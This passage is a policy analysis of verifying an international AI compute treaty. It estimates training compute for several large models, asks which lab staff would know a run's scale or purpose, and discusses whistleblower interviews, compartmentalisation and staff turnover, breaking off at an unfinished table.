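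Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has most of the figures needed for both formulas. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the hardware formula, Meta's figures are 16,384 H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. That was 41 per cent of each chip's peak speed, which is about 990 trillion by the figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Together the chips performed 6.55 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. Meta reports that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went on useful training, so the run would have lasted up to about 74 days. Meta also lists a set-up with 8,192 chips, and any time spent on that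 would make the run longer.

This agrees with Meta's record of interruptions, which covers 54 days of pre-training, or about three-quarters of such a run. But the check is weak, because any result longer than 54 days would also have agreed with it.

DeepSeek-V3 allows a better check, because DeepSeek published its chip-hours. The model formula gives the earlier figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. (Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and more than Llama 3 used.) Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. For the formulas to agree, each chip must have performed about 343 trillion operations per second, or 35 per cent of the H100's peak, which is believable and a little below Meta's figure.

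| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Days | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,384 H100 | 67 (calculated) | 41% (reported) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800 | 54 (from chip-hours) | 35% (calculated) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7 billion | 33.55 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | about 8,000 GB200 | 21 (estimated) | 21% (calculated) |

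The row for Microsoft AI's model uses the earlier estimate of about 510 hours, so its last figure is the least certain.

The share of peak speed is the hardest term to guess. Assuming Meta's 41 per cent for all three runs would give an estimate nearly a fifth too high for DeepSeek-V3 and about double the correct one for MAI-Thinking-1. The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles the peak speed, so 343 trillion is only about 17 per cent of that higher peak.

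A twofold error would rarely matter under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Meta's cluster would have passed after 42 hours.

### Who can't work without seeing the whole run?

The leads of a training run know its scale before it starts, because they choose the model's size to fit the compute they have. Meta trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a curve to the results. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used.

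The engineers who split the model across chips see nearly as much, because the three numbers they set multiply to the total number of chips. Llama 3 is too big for one chip, so Meta split the calculations within each layer into 8 parts and the stack of layers into 16, which spread one copy of the model over 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies side by side, each on different text, for a total of 16,384 chips.

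The run's settings also show the amount of text. Meta's schedule for adjusting the parameters covered 1.2 million steps. Each step processed 8 million tokens for nearly all of the first 2.87 trillion tokens, and 16 million after that. Those figures imply about 16.3 trillion tokens in total, 5 per cent more than Meta reports using. So an engineer who could read the settings file could calculate the run's compute on the first day.

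On-call staff, who restart the job when it fails, also have to see the whole job. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected. By Meta's counts, faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 268 of them (64 per cent), although the share given in its text is 58.7 per cent. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables 35.

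Each of these could stop the whole job. The chips exchange results after every step, about every six seconds by the figures above, so if one fails, they all have to wait. A slow chip is harder to find because it still seems to work, but it can hold back thousands of others. Meta's engineers had to compare communications from across the job to find the cause. An organiser who limited each on-call worker to a few racks would make the run much harder to keep going.

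Someone who monitors a run for three nights sees the number of chips, the speed and the progress so far, but doesn't need to know how long the run will last. Only those who stay to the end, or who see the planned number of steps, learn its full scale.

A run may not need many of these people. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other failures. Google has automated the search for chips that make arithmetic errors without reporting a fault, and *Gemini 2.5* describes cutting the time needed to find one from many hours to a few minutes. Five people each working 40 hours a week could keep one person on call for all 168 hours of the week, not counting holidays.

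Staff who allocate compute decide, or help decide, how many chips each project gets and for how long. They see a run's total chip-hours, and to convert that to FLOP they only have to guess what fraction of their peak speed the chips reach. They may never learn how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it is trained on.

### Who could work it out?

Cluster schedulers and network engineers could use the hardware formula. Meta's scheduling software accounts for the network's layout when it places a job, and the people who run it can presumably see when the job starts and how many chips it has. If they had watched Llama 3 train for 74 days and guessed that the chips averaged between 30 and 50 per cent of peak, they would have estimated between 3.1 and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the true figure.

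To work out the full scale of a run, someone has to know how many chips it used, what kind they were, and how long they ran. In a dataset from Epoch AI, PaLM used fewer chips than GPT-3 (6,144 compared with 10,000) but took eight times as much compute.

The people who decide the mixture of training data know the number of tokens best. They also have to follow the run if they change the mixture during training, as Meta did. It added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back on data that turned out to be poor. But the number of tokens is little help in estimating compute without the number of parameters. Llama 3 was trained on only 5 per cent more tokens than DeepSeek-V3 but took more than 11 times as much compute.

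Meta's fitted curve offers a way around this, because it links the best number of tokens directly to the compute budget. A data researcher with the original version could make a fair guess at the budget if the leads had followed the curve. An outsider couldn't use the published version, because its coefficients are so heavily rounded that they give 10.5 trillion tokens for Llama 3's budget, not the 16.55 trillion Meta reports.

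Storage engineers look after checkpoints, the copies of the model saved so that training can resume after a failure. A checkpoint's size shows roughly how many parameters the model has. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,250 gigabytes at two bytes each. Checkpoints saved during training are larger because they also hold several other numbers for each parameter, so an engineer would have to know what was in the file to estimate the parameter count. For a mixture-of-experts model, the file size reflects all the parameters, not only the active ones, and mistaking the total for the active count makes V3 look 18 times too big.

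Checkpoints could also reveal the number of chips. Meta saved a piece of each checkpoint, up to 4 gigabytes, from each GPU, so a storage engineer could count the pieces to learn how many GPUs there were and read their dates to see how long the run had lasted.

Finance staff can sometimes work out the size of a run from the bill. Dividing DeepSeek's total of $5.576 million for V3 by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour gives 2.788 million chip-hours. This works only when a company rents chips for one run and the invoice shows this. A company that owns its chips or rents a cluster for several years pays about the same whether it trains one large model or fifty small ones.

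### Who sees only a fragment?

Most evaluators see little besides the model's answers. Those who run the model themselves might be able to infer its number of parameters from how much memory it needs, but their tests don't show how much text it was trained on.

Evaluators who forecast a model's abilities are an exception. Before training Llama 3, Meta predicted how well it would do on a set of science questions. The prediction used results from small models trained with no more than 10²² FLOP and from older Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than that. To extend the trend to the final model, the forecasters had to know how much compute it would get. OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors names two leads for this kind of prediction, one of whom also helped monitor the training run.

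Researchers who work only on small experiments may get a very misleading idea of the final run's scale. Meta's largest experiment for its scaling curve used about 1/3,800 as much compute as the final run. Someone who cleans one source of text, or speeds up one calculation on a single chip, might learn even less about the scale.

Data centre technicians see a physical part of the cluster. Meta put 16 GPUs in each rack and 192 racks in each pod, so a technician responsible for one pod would see 3,072 GPUs, or 19 per cent of those used for Llama 3. Seeing one pod could be enough to expose a breach of the treaty, because at Llama 3's speed a pod would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over nine days. The technician would still have to know that the pod was training a model.

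An electrical engineer at the data centre could tell from sudden changes in power use that a very large group of machines was working on one job, and could estimate how many there were from the power each one draws. The GPUs for Llama 3 could draw about 11.5 megawatts (16,384 × 700 watts), not counting cooling or other equipment. Meta reports that power use across the data centre could change suddenly by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together.

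### An estimate from GPT-4's list

The table counts people by the tasks listed for them in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Many did more than one task, so each person appears only in the first row that fits. All 14 engineers under distributed training, for example, also monitored the run.

The low count includes people who could hardly do their jobs without knowing the full scale of the run. In the training jobs, these are 17 of the 18 core contributors, who presumably stayed for most of the run. The eighteenth managed the dataset team and needed to know the number of tokens but not the number of parameters. The high count adds people who could probably work out the full scale from what they saw.

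| Job | What they see | People on GPT-4's list | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training leads | every term | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Engineers who split the model | every term | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Other on-call staff | chips, speed, progress | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Optimisation and architecture | parameters, planned steps | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Data | tokens | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| Cluster scheduling and network | chips, time | 8 | 0 | 8 |
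| Checkpoint storage and outside cluster staff | file sizes, chips, time | not listed | 0 | 6 |
| Compute allocation | chips, time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Senior management | the budget | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Contracting and finance | cost | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Capability evaluators | test results | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Estimated total** | | **97** | **22** | **74** |

Several of these numbers are partly guesses. The six training leads have titles that cover the whole run: the overall lead and the leads for supercomputing, infrastructure, throughput, execution, and architecture and data. OpenAI's list doesn't separate people who set the data mixture from those who prepared one source, so the high count for data includes a little under half of the 27. The senior managers are six people listed under "additional contributions" without a task. Two of them, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever,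 almost certainly knew the scale.

OpenAI's list has no heading for storage and leaves out Microsoft's staff. The Swiss list for Apertus, which includes the supercomputer centre's engineers, names 16 people under infrastructure, six more than OpenAI lists for scaling the cluster. That difference is the table's high count for storage and outside staff, though the true number at Microsoft may have been higher.

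The high total is about a quarter of the roughly 280 people OpenAI named for GPT-4, and the low total is about 8 per cent. The estimate covers only what people learn by doing their jobs. Some people in the low count may not have known the exact figure, and others outside the high count probably heard it from a colleague, since OpenAI was training a commercial product and its staff had little reason to keep the figure from each other.

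The estimate also covers only pre-training, which used nearly all the compute in models of that period. Post-training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Google says it increased the compute for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5, and newer reasoning models may use far more. If so, an insider who saw only pre-training would underestimate the total compute. Of the 12 people on GPT-4's main reinforcement learning runs, only three also monitored pre-training.

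Larger clusters won't necessarily raise the estimate of how many people know a run's full scale by much. Epoch AI's dataset lists 25,000 chips for GPT-4 and 200,000 for xAI's Grok 4, but many of the extra staff for a cluster that size would be repair technicians, who each see only a small part of it.

### What changes when a run uses several sites?

When a run is spread over several data centres, the staff at each one no longer see all of it. *Gemini* describes how Google trained the first Gemini models by keeping each copy of the model within one group of chips and running further copies in other groups, some in other data centres. An engineer at one site could still learn how many parameters the model had and how long the run lasted, but to work out the full scale of the run, she would also need to know how many other groups there were.

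The people who control the whole run can still see its full scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with a single program that coordinated all the chips and, according to the company, had "a global view of the system state". Anyone with full access to that program could presumably see how many chips were working at each site. The staff who allocate compute and the engineers who manage the links between sites would also know how many sites there were.

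If the cluster, storage and outside staff in the table each saw only one site, the high count would fall from 74 to 60. The low count would stay at 22, because it includes only people who see the whole run. Splitting a run across sites therefore reduces the number of people who could infer its scale, but hardly changes the number who have to know it.

The size of each site also matters. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 chips. Each group had a combined peak speed of about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and at 40 per cent of that speed it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Staff at such a site could expose a breach without knowing that the other sites existed.

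Splitting a run across much smaller sites would hide more of its scale from the staff at each one. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* includes clusters at or below that size in its simulations. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Twenty such sites could do it together in 90 days if they lost no time communicating, but in practice it would take more, because links between sites are slower than those inside a data centre. A technician at one site would see only 16 chips doing at most a twentieth of the run, and nothing there would exceed either limit.

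## Who has to know what the run is for?

In a state-backed run staffed like GPT-4's, where people were told only what their jobs required, perhaps 13 of about 230 workers would know what the finished model was for. As many as 170 could probably work it out from their tasks. Most of them would not be among the 22 to 74 people who know the run's scale, so only 4 to 27 people could tell an inspector both the purpose and the scale. These figures are rough. In an ordinary company, almost everyone knows the purpose because the company plans to sell the model.

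### Why an insider may know one and not the other

A training run uses chips in much the same way whether the finished model will translate documents or help design weapons, so an engineer who knows how large the run is may not know what the model is for. An evaluator may find that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and guess from the choice of tests that someone wants it to have that skill, without knowing how large the run was.

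Neither of them necessarily knows whether their employer declared the run. Executives, lawyers and officials handle declarations, and an engineer may reasonably assume that someone filed the right forms.

A witness needs to know the run's purpose only if the rule depends on it, as a ban on training models to design weapons would. The draft treaty's compute limit doesn't depend on purpose, but it's less clear whether its research restrictions do. Scher and colleagues would stop work that advances AI towards superintelligence but allow work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. To apply that rule, an inspector would have to judge what a new method does. A researcher who understands the method could explain it without knowing why her government paid for it.

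Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about three kinds of violation. The table's last column adds what these staff might still not know.

| Violation | Staff who would have information | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known run | researchers and engineers who work on it | what their employer declared |
| Undeclared work on a known cluster | researchers and engineers, and the staff who manage the cluster | what the work is for |
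| An undeclared cluster | researchers and engineers, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and finance and legal staff | what the chips are computing |

For all three violations, the list also includes the officials who ordered it and anyone who tampers with the monitoring, who would know at least that somebody wants to deceive the inspectors. Few people may have the skills to tamper with it. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors could perhaps identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report.

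### Four groups of witnesses

The next table sorts a hypothetical workforce of 232 people by what they know. It starts with the jobs on GPT-4's list and adds 40 annotators, the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It also includes 20 officials, based on a guess of five at each of four government bodies like those behind South Korea's project. The middle column applies if people know only what their jobs require, and the last applies if they also work out whatever they can from what they see.

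| Job | People | Only what the job requires | Also what they could work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leads | 6 | 2 both, 4 scale | 6 both |
| Senior management | 6 | 2 both, 4 neither | 6 both |
| Compute allocation | 2 | 2 scale | 2 both |
| Model, cluster and storage engineers | 41 | 11 scale, 30 neither | 41 scale |
| Contracting and finance | 6 | 6 neither | 6 scale |
| Data | 27 | 27 neither | 12 both, 15 neither |
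| Capability evaluators | 15 | 1 scale, 14 neither | 1 both, 14 purpose |
| Post-training, vision and long documents | 69 | 4 purpose, 65 neither | 69 purpose |
| Government officials | 20 | 5 purpose, 15 neither | 20 purpose |
| Annotators | 40 | 40 neither | 40 purpose |
| **Total** | **232** | **4 both, 18 scale, 9 purpose, 201 neither** | **27 both, 47 scale, 143 purpose, 15 neither** |

An estimated 4 to 27 people therefore know both the scale and the purpose of the run, 18 to 47 know only the scale, 9 to 143 know only the purpose, and 15 to 201 know neither. The counts for scale come from the earlier estimate of who could calculate a run's compute.

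The counts for purpose are new and depend on judgements about each job. In the middle column, the overall lead and the lead for architecture and data need to know the purpose because they choose what to build. So do the chief executive and the chief scientist. Four people who directed the collection of human feedback have to tell annotators what a good answer looks like, and five officials at the ministry have to know what they are paying for. The workforce total is too high if any evaluators or managers also appear in the post-training group.

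Post-training staff and annotators account for 105 of the 134 people in the gap between the low and high counts for purpose only. If their tasks are general, such as polite conversation and ordinary coding, the true number is probably near the bottom of the range, because such tasks suit almost any purpose. Specialised tasks would push it towards the top.

An inspector can also put two partial accounts together. Suppose a rule forbids large runs for one particular purpose, so that proving a breach takes evidence of both. If *b* people know both facts, *s* know only the scale and *u* know only the purpose, and each person has an independent chance *p* of speaking, the chance that the inspector learns both facts is

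1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ × [1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)ˢ) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵘ)]

With the 1 per cent chance of speaking assumed earlier, this gives 5 per cent for the low counts and 46 per cent for the high ones. If the inspector listened only to people who knew both facts, the figures would be 4 and 24 per cent. Combining accounts therefore helps a good deal when many people can infer something, but hardly at all when few can. The inspector would also have to show that the two witnesses worked on the same run, for example by matching dates or the name of the model.

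### What do laboratories keep from their own staff?

Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects article, calls the structure of training teams at the leading labs "a closely guarded secret", so outsiders can rarely tell who inside is told what. Practices seem to vary between labs. Moonshot reportedly has no barriers between departments, while Alibaba planned to split its Qwen team by stage of training.

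Commercial secrecy mostly protects methods. A better training method can be worth a great deal to a rival. Scher, in his 2026 paper on research restrictions, points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. A company can put technical controls on the 1,250 gigabytes that hold DeepSeek-V3's parameters, but not on an idea that an employee can explain in a sentence, so the obvious protection is to tell fewer people. Scher also doubts that a company's security would hold against a well-resourced state.

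Keeping training methods secret does little to hide what a model is for. An engineer whose employer kept a new method from her would still know that the company meant to sell the result. A government with a banned project would have the opposite priority. It might copy its methods from published papers and hide only its purpose. An inspector therefore can't assume that a state would tell its staff as much about the purpose as a company does.

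### What does compartmentalisation cost?

Lambert advises laboratories to avoid information silos between individuals as well as teams. People training a model need to build quickly on their colleagues' latest findings, and even colleagues who want to share struggle to keep each other informed when results change every week. He accepts that some silos are inevitable because the best employees carry so much knowledge in their heads, but he thinks laboratories should still work against them.

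He also warns against separating engineers too sharply from the people who train models. Engineers have to build tools for the next model as well as the current one, and they can't know what the next one will need without talking to the researchers. A laboratory whose organisation grows too complicated may do plenty of good small-scale research and still fail to combine it into a strong model.

Silos can prevent most of the possible contact within a team. A team of 40 people contains 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). If the same people worked in four sealed groups of ten, only 180 of those pairs could talk. Most of the other 600 pairs would never have needed to, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

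Delays add up fastest in the experiments before the main run. Hugging Face ran more than 100 tests for SmolLM3 in about four weeks. If twenty of them had to run in sequence, and each result took an extra day to reach the next researcher, the testing would have taken nearly three weeks longer.

Silos can also make faults harder to find, since engineers may have to search the whole job for one slow chip, as Meta's did with Llama 3. If restricted access had delayed that search by a day, the 16,384 chips would have spent about 393,000 chip-hours at reduced speed, worth about $790,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is a small part of the cost of a run lasting more than two months, and a determined government would probably pay it. An error in the data or code that nobody noticed for weeks would do more damage, since the team might have to start again.

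None of this measures how much compartmentalisation hinders training in practice, and Lambert was writing about companies that want to move fast. He also allows for some separation, saying that a training team needs "extreme isolation from other company goals" to concentrate.

His advice is mainly about technical results, and a project can probably restrict knowledge of its purpose with less disruption. A network engineer does the same job whatever the model is for. The people who choose the data, write the tests or reward the model's answers would find it harder to work without knowing the purpose, because they need to know what counts as success. An inspector who wants to learn the purpose should therefore start with them, even though they may know nothing about the hardware.

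How much silos slow a project also depends on how new the work is. A team repeating a published recipe has fewer discoveries to share than one trying to overtake the leading laboratories, so silos should slow it less. Inspectors can therefore rely more on this slowdown when they are looking for a frontier project than when they are looking for a copy of an old model.

### How could an inspector ask the staff?

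Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year, because neither needs new technology. Both methods depend on whether people can speak safely.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers who are employees, contractors, suppliers or public officials, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. Confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation in good faith. Countries would offer asylum and safe travel, and punishing a whistleblower would itself break the treaty. International nuclear safeguards have no equivalent protection, so an informant depends on the laws of the country she is informing on.

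Researchers are less sure about paying whistleblowers. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The 2025 draft treaty is more hesitant, since a state may see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it. Rewards could also attract false accusations. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only when someone else can confirm the claim. That seems sensible, though it would favour people who report the size of a training run over those who report its purpose. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to confirm what an official said about a model's purpose.

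Baker and colleagues also explain how employees could talk to inspectors without their employer finding out who said what. The employer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away. Meeting in person matters because a government might watch its citizens' homes or break into their computers, and ordinary encryption can't hide what someone types from a camera behind her desk.

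During the visit, an employee could check what her employer had declared. The employer would first load its declarations onto a computer. These would include training code and a record of how it divided its chips between projects. The inspectors would take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that the employer had made the same claims elsewhere. The employee would then read the parts that concerned her work. Representatives of both sides would supervise her but could not see the screen.

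This would help an engineer who knows the scale of a run but not whether her employer declared it. She could compare the declared number of chips with the number she worked on, and report a mismatch without revealing any code. It would be less useful for testing a false statement about purpose. If a government falsely declared that a model was for translation, honest engineers could confirm every hardware figure and have no reason to object. To test the stated purpose, the inspectors would also have to invite evaluators, data researchers and post-training staff.

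The number of interviews looks manageable for a laboratory. If each person has an hour-long interview every three months, one interviewer holding 1,000 interviews a year could cover 250 people.

| Staff who visit | Visits a year | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 232 (the workforce above) | 928 | 1 |
| 5,300 (Anthropic) | 21,200 | 21 |
| 100,000 (roughly the size of Amazon's cloud division, or of the chipmaker TSMC) | 400,000 | 400 |

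Baker and colleagues think it is impractical to send everyone from the largest companies, so they would limit visits to the most relevant staff. To reassure employers, they would agree the questions in advance. An employer could ask its staff afterwards whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets.

### Who should sit in the interview?

An interview can reveal a violation even if the interviewee wants to hide it, because colleagues may contradict each other. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or still worked on related ones. Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's home country supervise the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewer.

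That safeguard could defeat the purpose of the interview. A researcher would be taking a serious risk if she told the truth about a secret project in front of an official from her own government. Scher and Thiergart's earlier proposal seems better on this point, since it calls for neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise between foreign and neutral interviewers, in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to ask the questions.

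Whom to interview matters as much as the setting. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributor lists for six models, including 470 people for GPT-5 and 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3, and got 2,708. They then raised the total to allow for companies that publish no list. The estimate of 5,000 now looks too low, because Anthropic alone had about 2,970 technical employees in September 2026.

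They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Such people would almost certainly know the scale of any run they led. But inspectors who interviewed only famous researchers would miss the officials, evaluators and annotators, who make up just over half of the purpose-only group on both the low and the high count.

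Polygraphs are unlikely to settle whether someone is telling the truth. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Scher proposes more research into lie detection and thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that research because governments could abuse the results. A government could use a reliable lie detector to find whistleblowers as well as violators.

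Scher also proposes a cheaper measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way. The choice of divisions would matter here too, because five infrastructure engineers could sign in good faith while an evaluator knew the statement was false. Scher considers the measure useless against a highly competent adversary, but it could discourage an ordinary company, particularly if signing a false statement were a crime.

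Staff also have to be able to recognise a violation. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, which Scher cites as a precedent for leaders who want their staff to come forward. An order like that helps only if people know what the rules allow, so he proposes teaching researchers what the restrictions cover and how to report a breach.

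### Can an inspector trust the staff list?

Visits and interviews fail if the employer keeps the important people away. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the employer's staff list with publications and social media, ask people questions that someone in their role should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff in each role is roughly normal. Any member of the group could also tell the inspectors if the employer had sent impostors or left people out.

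It is hard to say what a normal number is. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini, so the largest core group is more than eight times the size of the smallest. Core contributors made up 30 to 57 per cent of each model's list. Counts for the same model can also differ. Baker and colleagues found 529 contributors to Llama 3, while Scher and colleagues give 559 authors.

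The check would work better for narrow tasks. Keeping one person on call at all hours takes about five people, and OpenAI credited 24 with watching GPT-4's pre-training. If a laboratory declared a run of similar size and named two people for that job, an inspector would have good reason to ask who else covered the shifts. The inspector would also have reason to question a laboratory with far more engineers than its declared runs seem to need. Inspectors would have to update these staffing norms often, because AI agents are taking over some of the work.

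An inspector can do the same kind of rough check on a run's declared purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. An inspector could see that this was odd without an informant, although that wouldn't prove the claim false.

### What if a state is determined to hide the purpose?

Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these incentives would overcome a state's major effort to divide up information and secure its employees' loyalty. The proposals for visits, staff lists and signed statements suit a known laboratory that might be hiding part of its work, because employees can visit an inspector's office only if their employer admits that they exist and lets them go. Finding an undeclared project would depend more on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers who make contact on their own.

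Under the draft treaty, inspectors could look for missing people by tracking where researchers with experience in restricted fields now work, in the spirit of a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They could then notice if several specialists stopped publishing and nobody could say who employed them. But this would reveal little about officials, who have no such research record. It would therefore be more likely to lead inspectors to someone who knows the run's scale than to someone who knows only its purpose.

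A whistleblower's report also has to lead to an inspection. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so the draft seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The treaty banning chemical weapons gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

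AI agents could reduce the number of people who need to know what a run is for, since an agent can do work that once took a team, such as writing tests or grading answers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would know that the project had something to hide.

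## How many people leave, and what do they take with them?

If 200 people know about a training run at any one time, and the laboratory replaces the 15 per cent of them who leave each year, 290 people will have known about it after three years. A count on a single day would miss the 90 who have left. Outside estimates for the leading American laboratories imply that about 4 to 20 per cent of staff leave each year, and many of them go straight to a rival.

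### How often do people leave?

The leading American laboratories don't seem to publish departure rates, so the figures come from firms that track careers from the outside. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used its own database of more than 650 million professionals to measure the share of employees who were still at their company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If 80 per cent stay for two years and the same share of those remaining leaves each year, the yearly departure rate is about 11 per cent (1 − √0.8).

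SignalFire invests in start-ups and its report promotes its database, so a second source is useful. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff.

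Zeki gives the number of hires for each departure, which isn't a departure rate. A laboratory of 100 people that loses 15 in a year has a ratio of 2 if it hires 30 and a ratio of 10 if it hires 150. But Zeki also gives yearly growth for three of the laboratories, and the two figures together allow an estimate. If a laboratory makes *r* hires per departure and grows by a share *g* in a year, departures as a share of its average staff are

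*g* / ((*r* − 1) × (1 + *g*/2))

| Laboratory | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly departures | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Implied yearly departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | unclear |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 | no growth figure |

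The two methods agree fairly well for OpenAI. Zeki's lower figure for Anthropic may be partly due to growth, since most of the company's staff joined recently and have had little time to leave. DeepMind's rate is impossible to estimate precisely because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for a single year or quarter. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2, and with average growth of 27 per cent the formula gives a rate between 2 and 24 per cent.

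Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in SignalFire's table means very little. Anthropic had only about 85 employees in early 2023, so a gap of two percentage points is about two people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes a similar point about the short histories of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left. Despite the headline, this is compatible with SignalFire's earlier report, which puts Meta last of the four, because a company can maintain that ratio while losing a fifth of its people every year.

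People also leave projects by moving to other work within the same company. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind since it came out in 2021. That is about 11 per cent a year, close to SignalFire's figure for the whole laboratory. Nolan adds, citing the Financial Times, that DeepMind moved most of the original authors to other work in the year to July 2026. The team therefore turned over much faster than the company. Someone who transfers out of a secret project knows as much about it as someone who resigns.

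The best evidence for a Chinese laboratory comes from DeepSeek's contributor lists. At most 15 per cent of the people named on the first list were missing from the list a year later. This isn't a proper departure rate, because the lists include some people who had already left.

### Where do they go?

Many of them go to a few competitors. Zeki found that 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some had held very senior jobs. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and almost certainly knew the full scale of its training runs, joined OpenAI in June.

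In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for its new Superintelligence Labs from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. So some researchers may have worked at three frontier laboratories in about two years.

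Employees who leave a lab together may later split up, as happened at Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the start-up in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch had returned to Meta by October, and in January 2026 co-founder Luke Metz and technology chief Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI. In late July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to announce a departure or leave, and The Information reported that she would return to OpenAI.

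The people who went back to OpenAI don't add to the number who know the secrets it had before they left, but they also know what Thinking Machines tried while they were away.

The senior staff who resigned from Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026 may spread their knowledge less widely than people leaving an American laboratory would, because the Chinese government now limits where some of them can travel.

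### What fits in a person's head?

A researcher can remember the main facts about a training run, such as the three numbers that describe the scale of Llama 3 (parameters, tokens and chips), but the model has far too many parameters for anyone to memorise their values.

| Knowledge | What a person can remember | What would require files |
|---|---|---|
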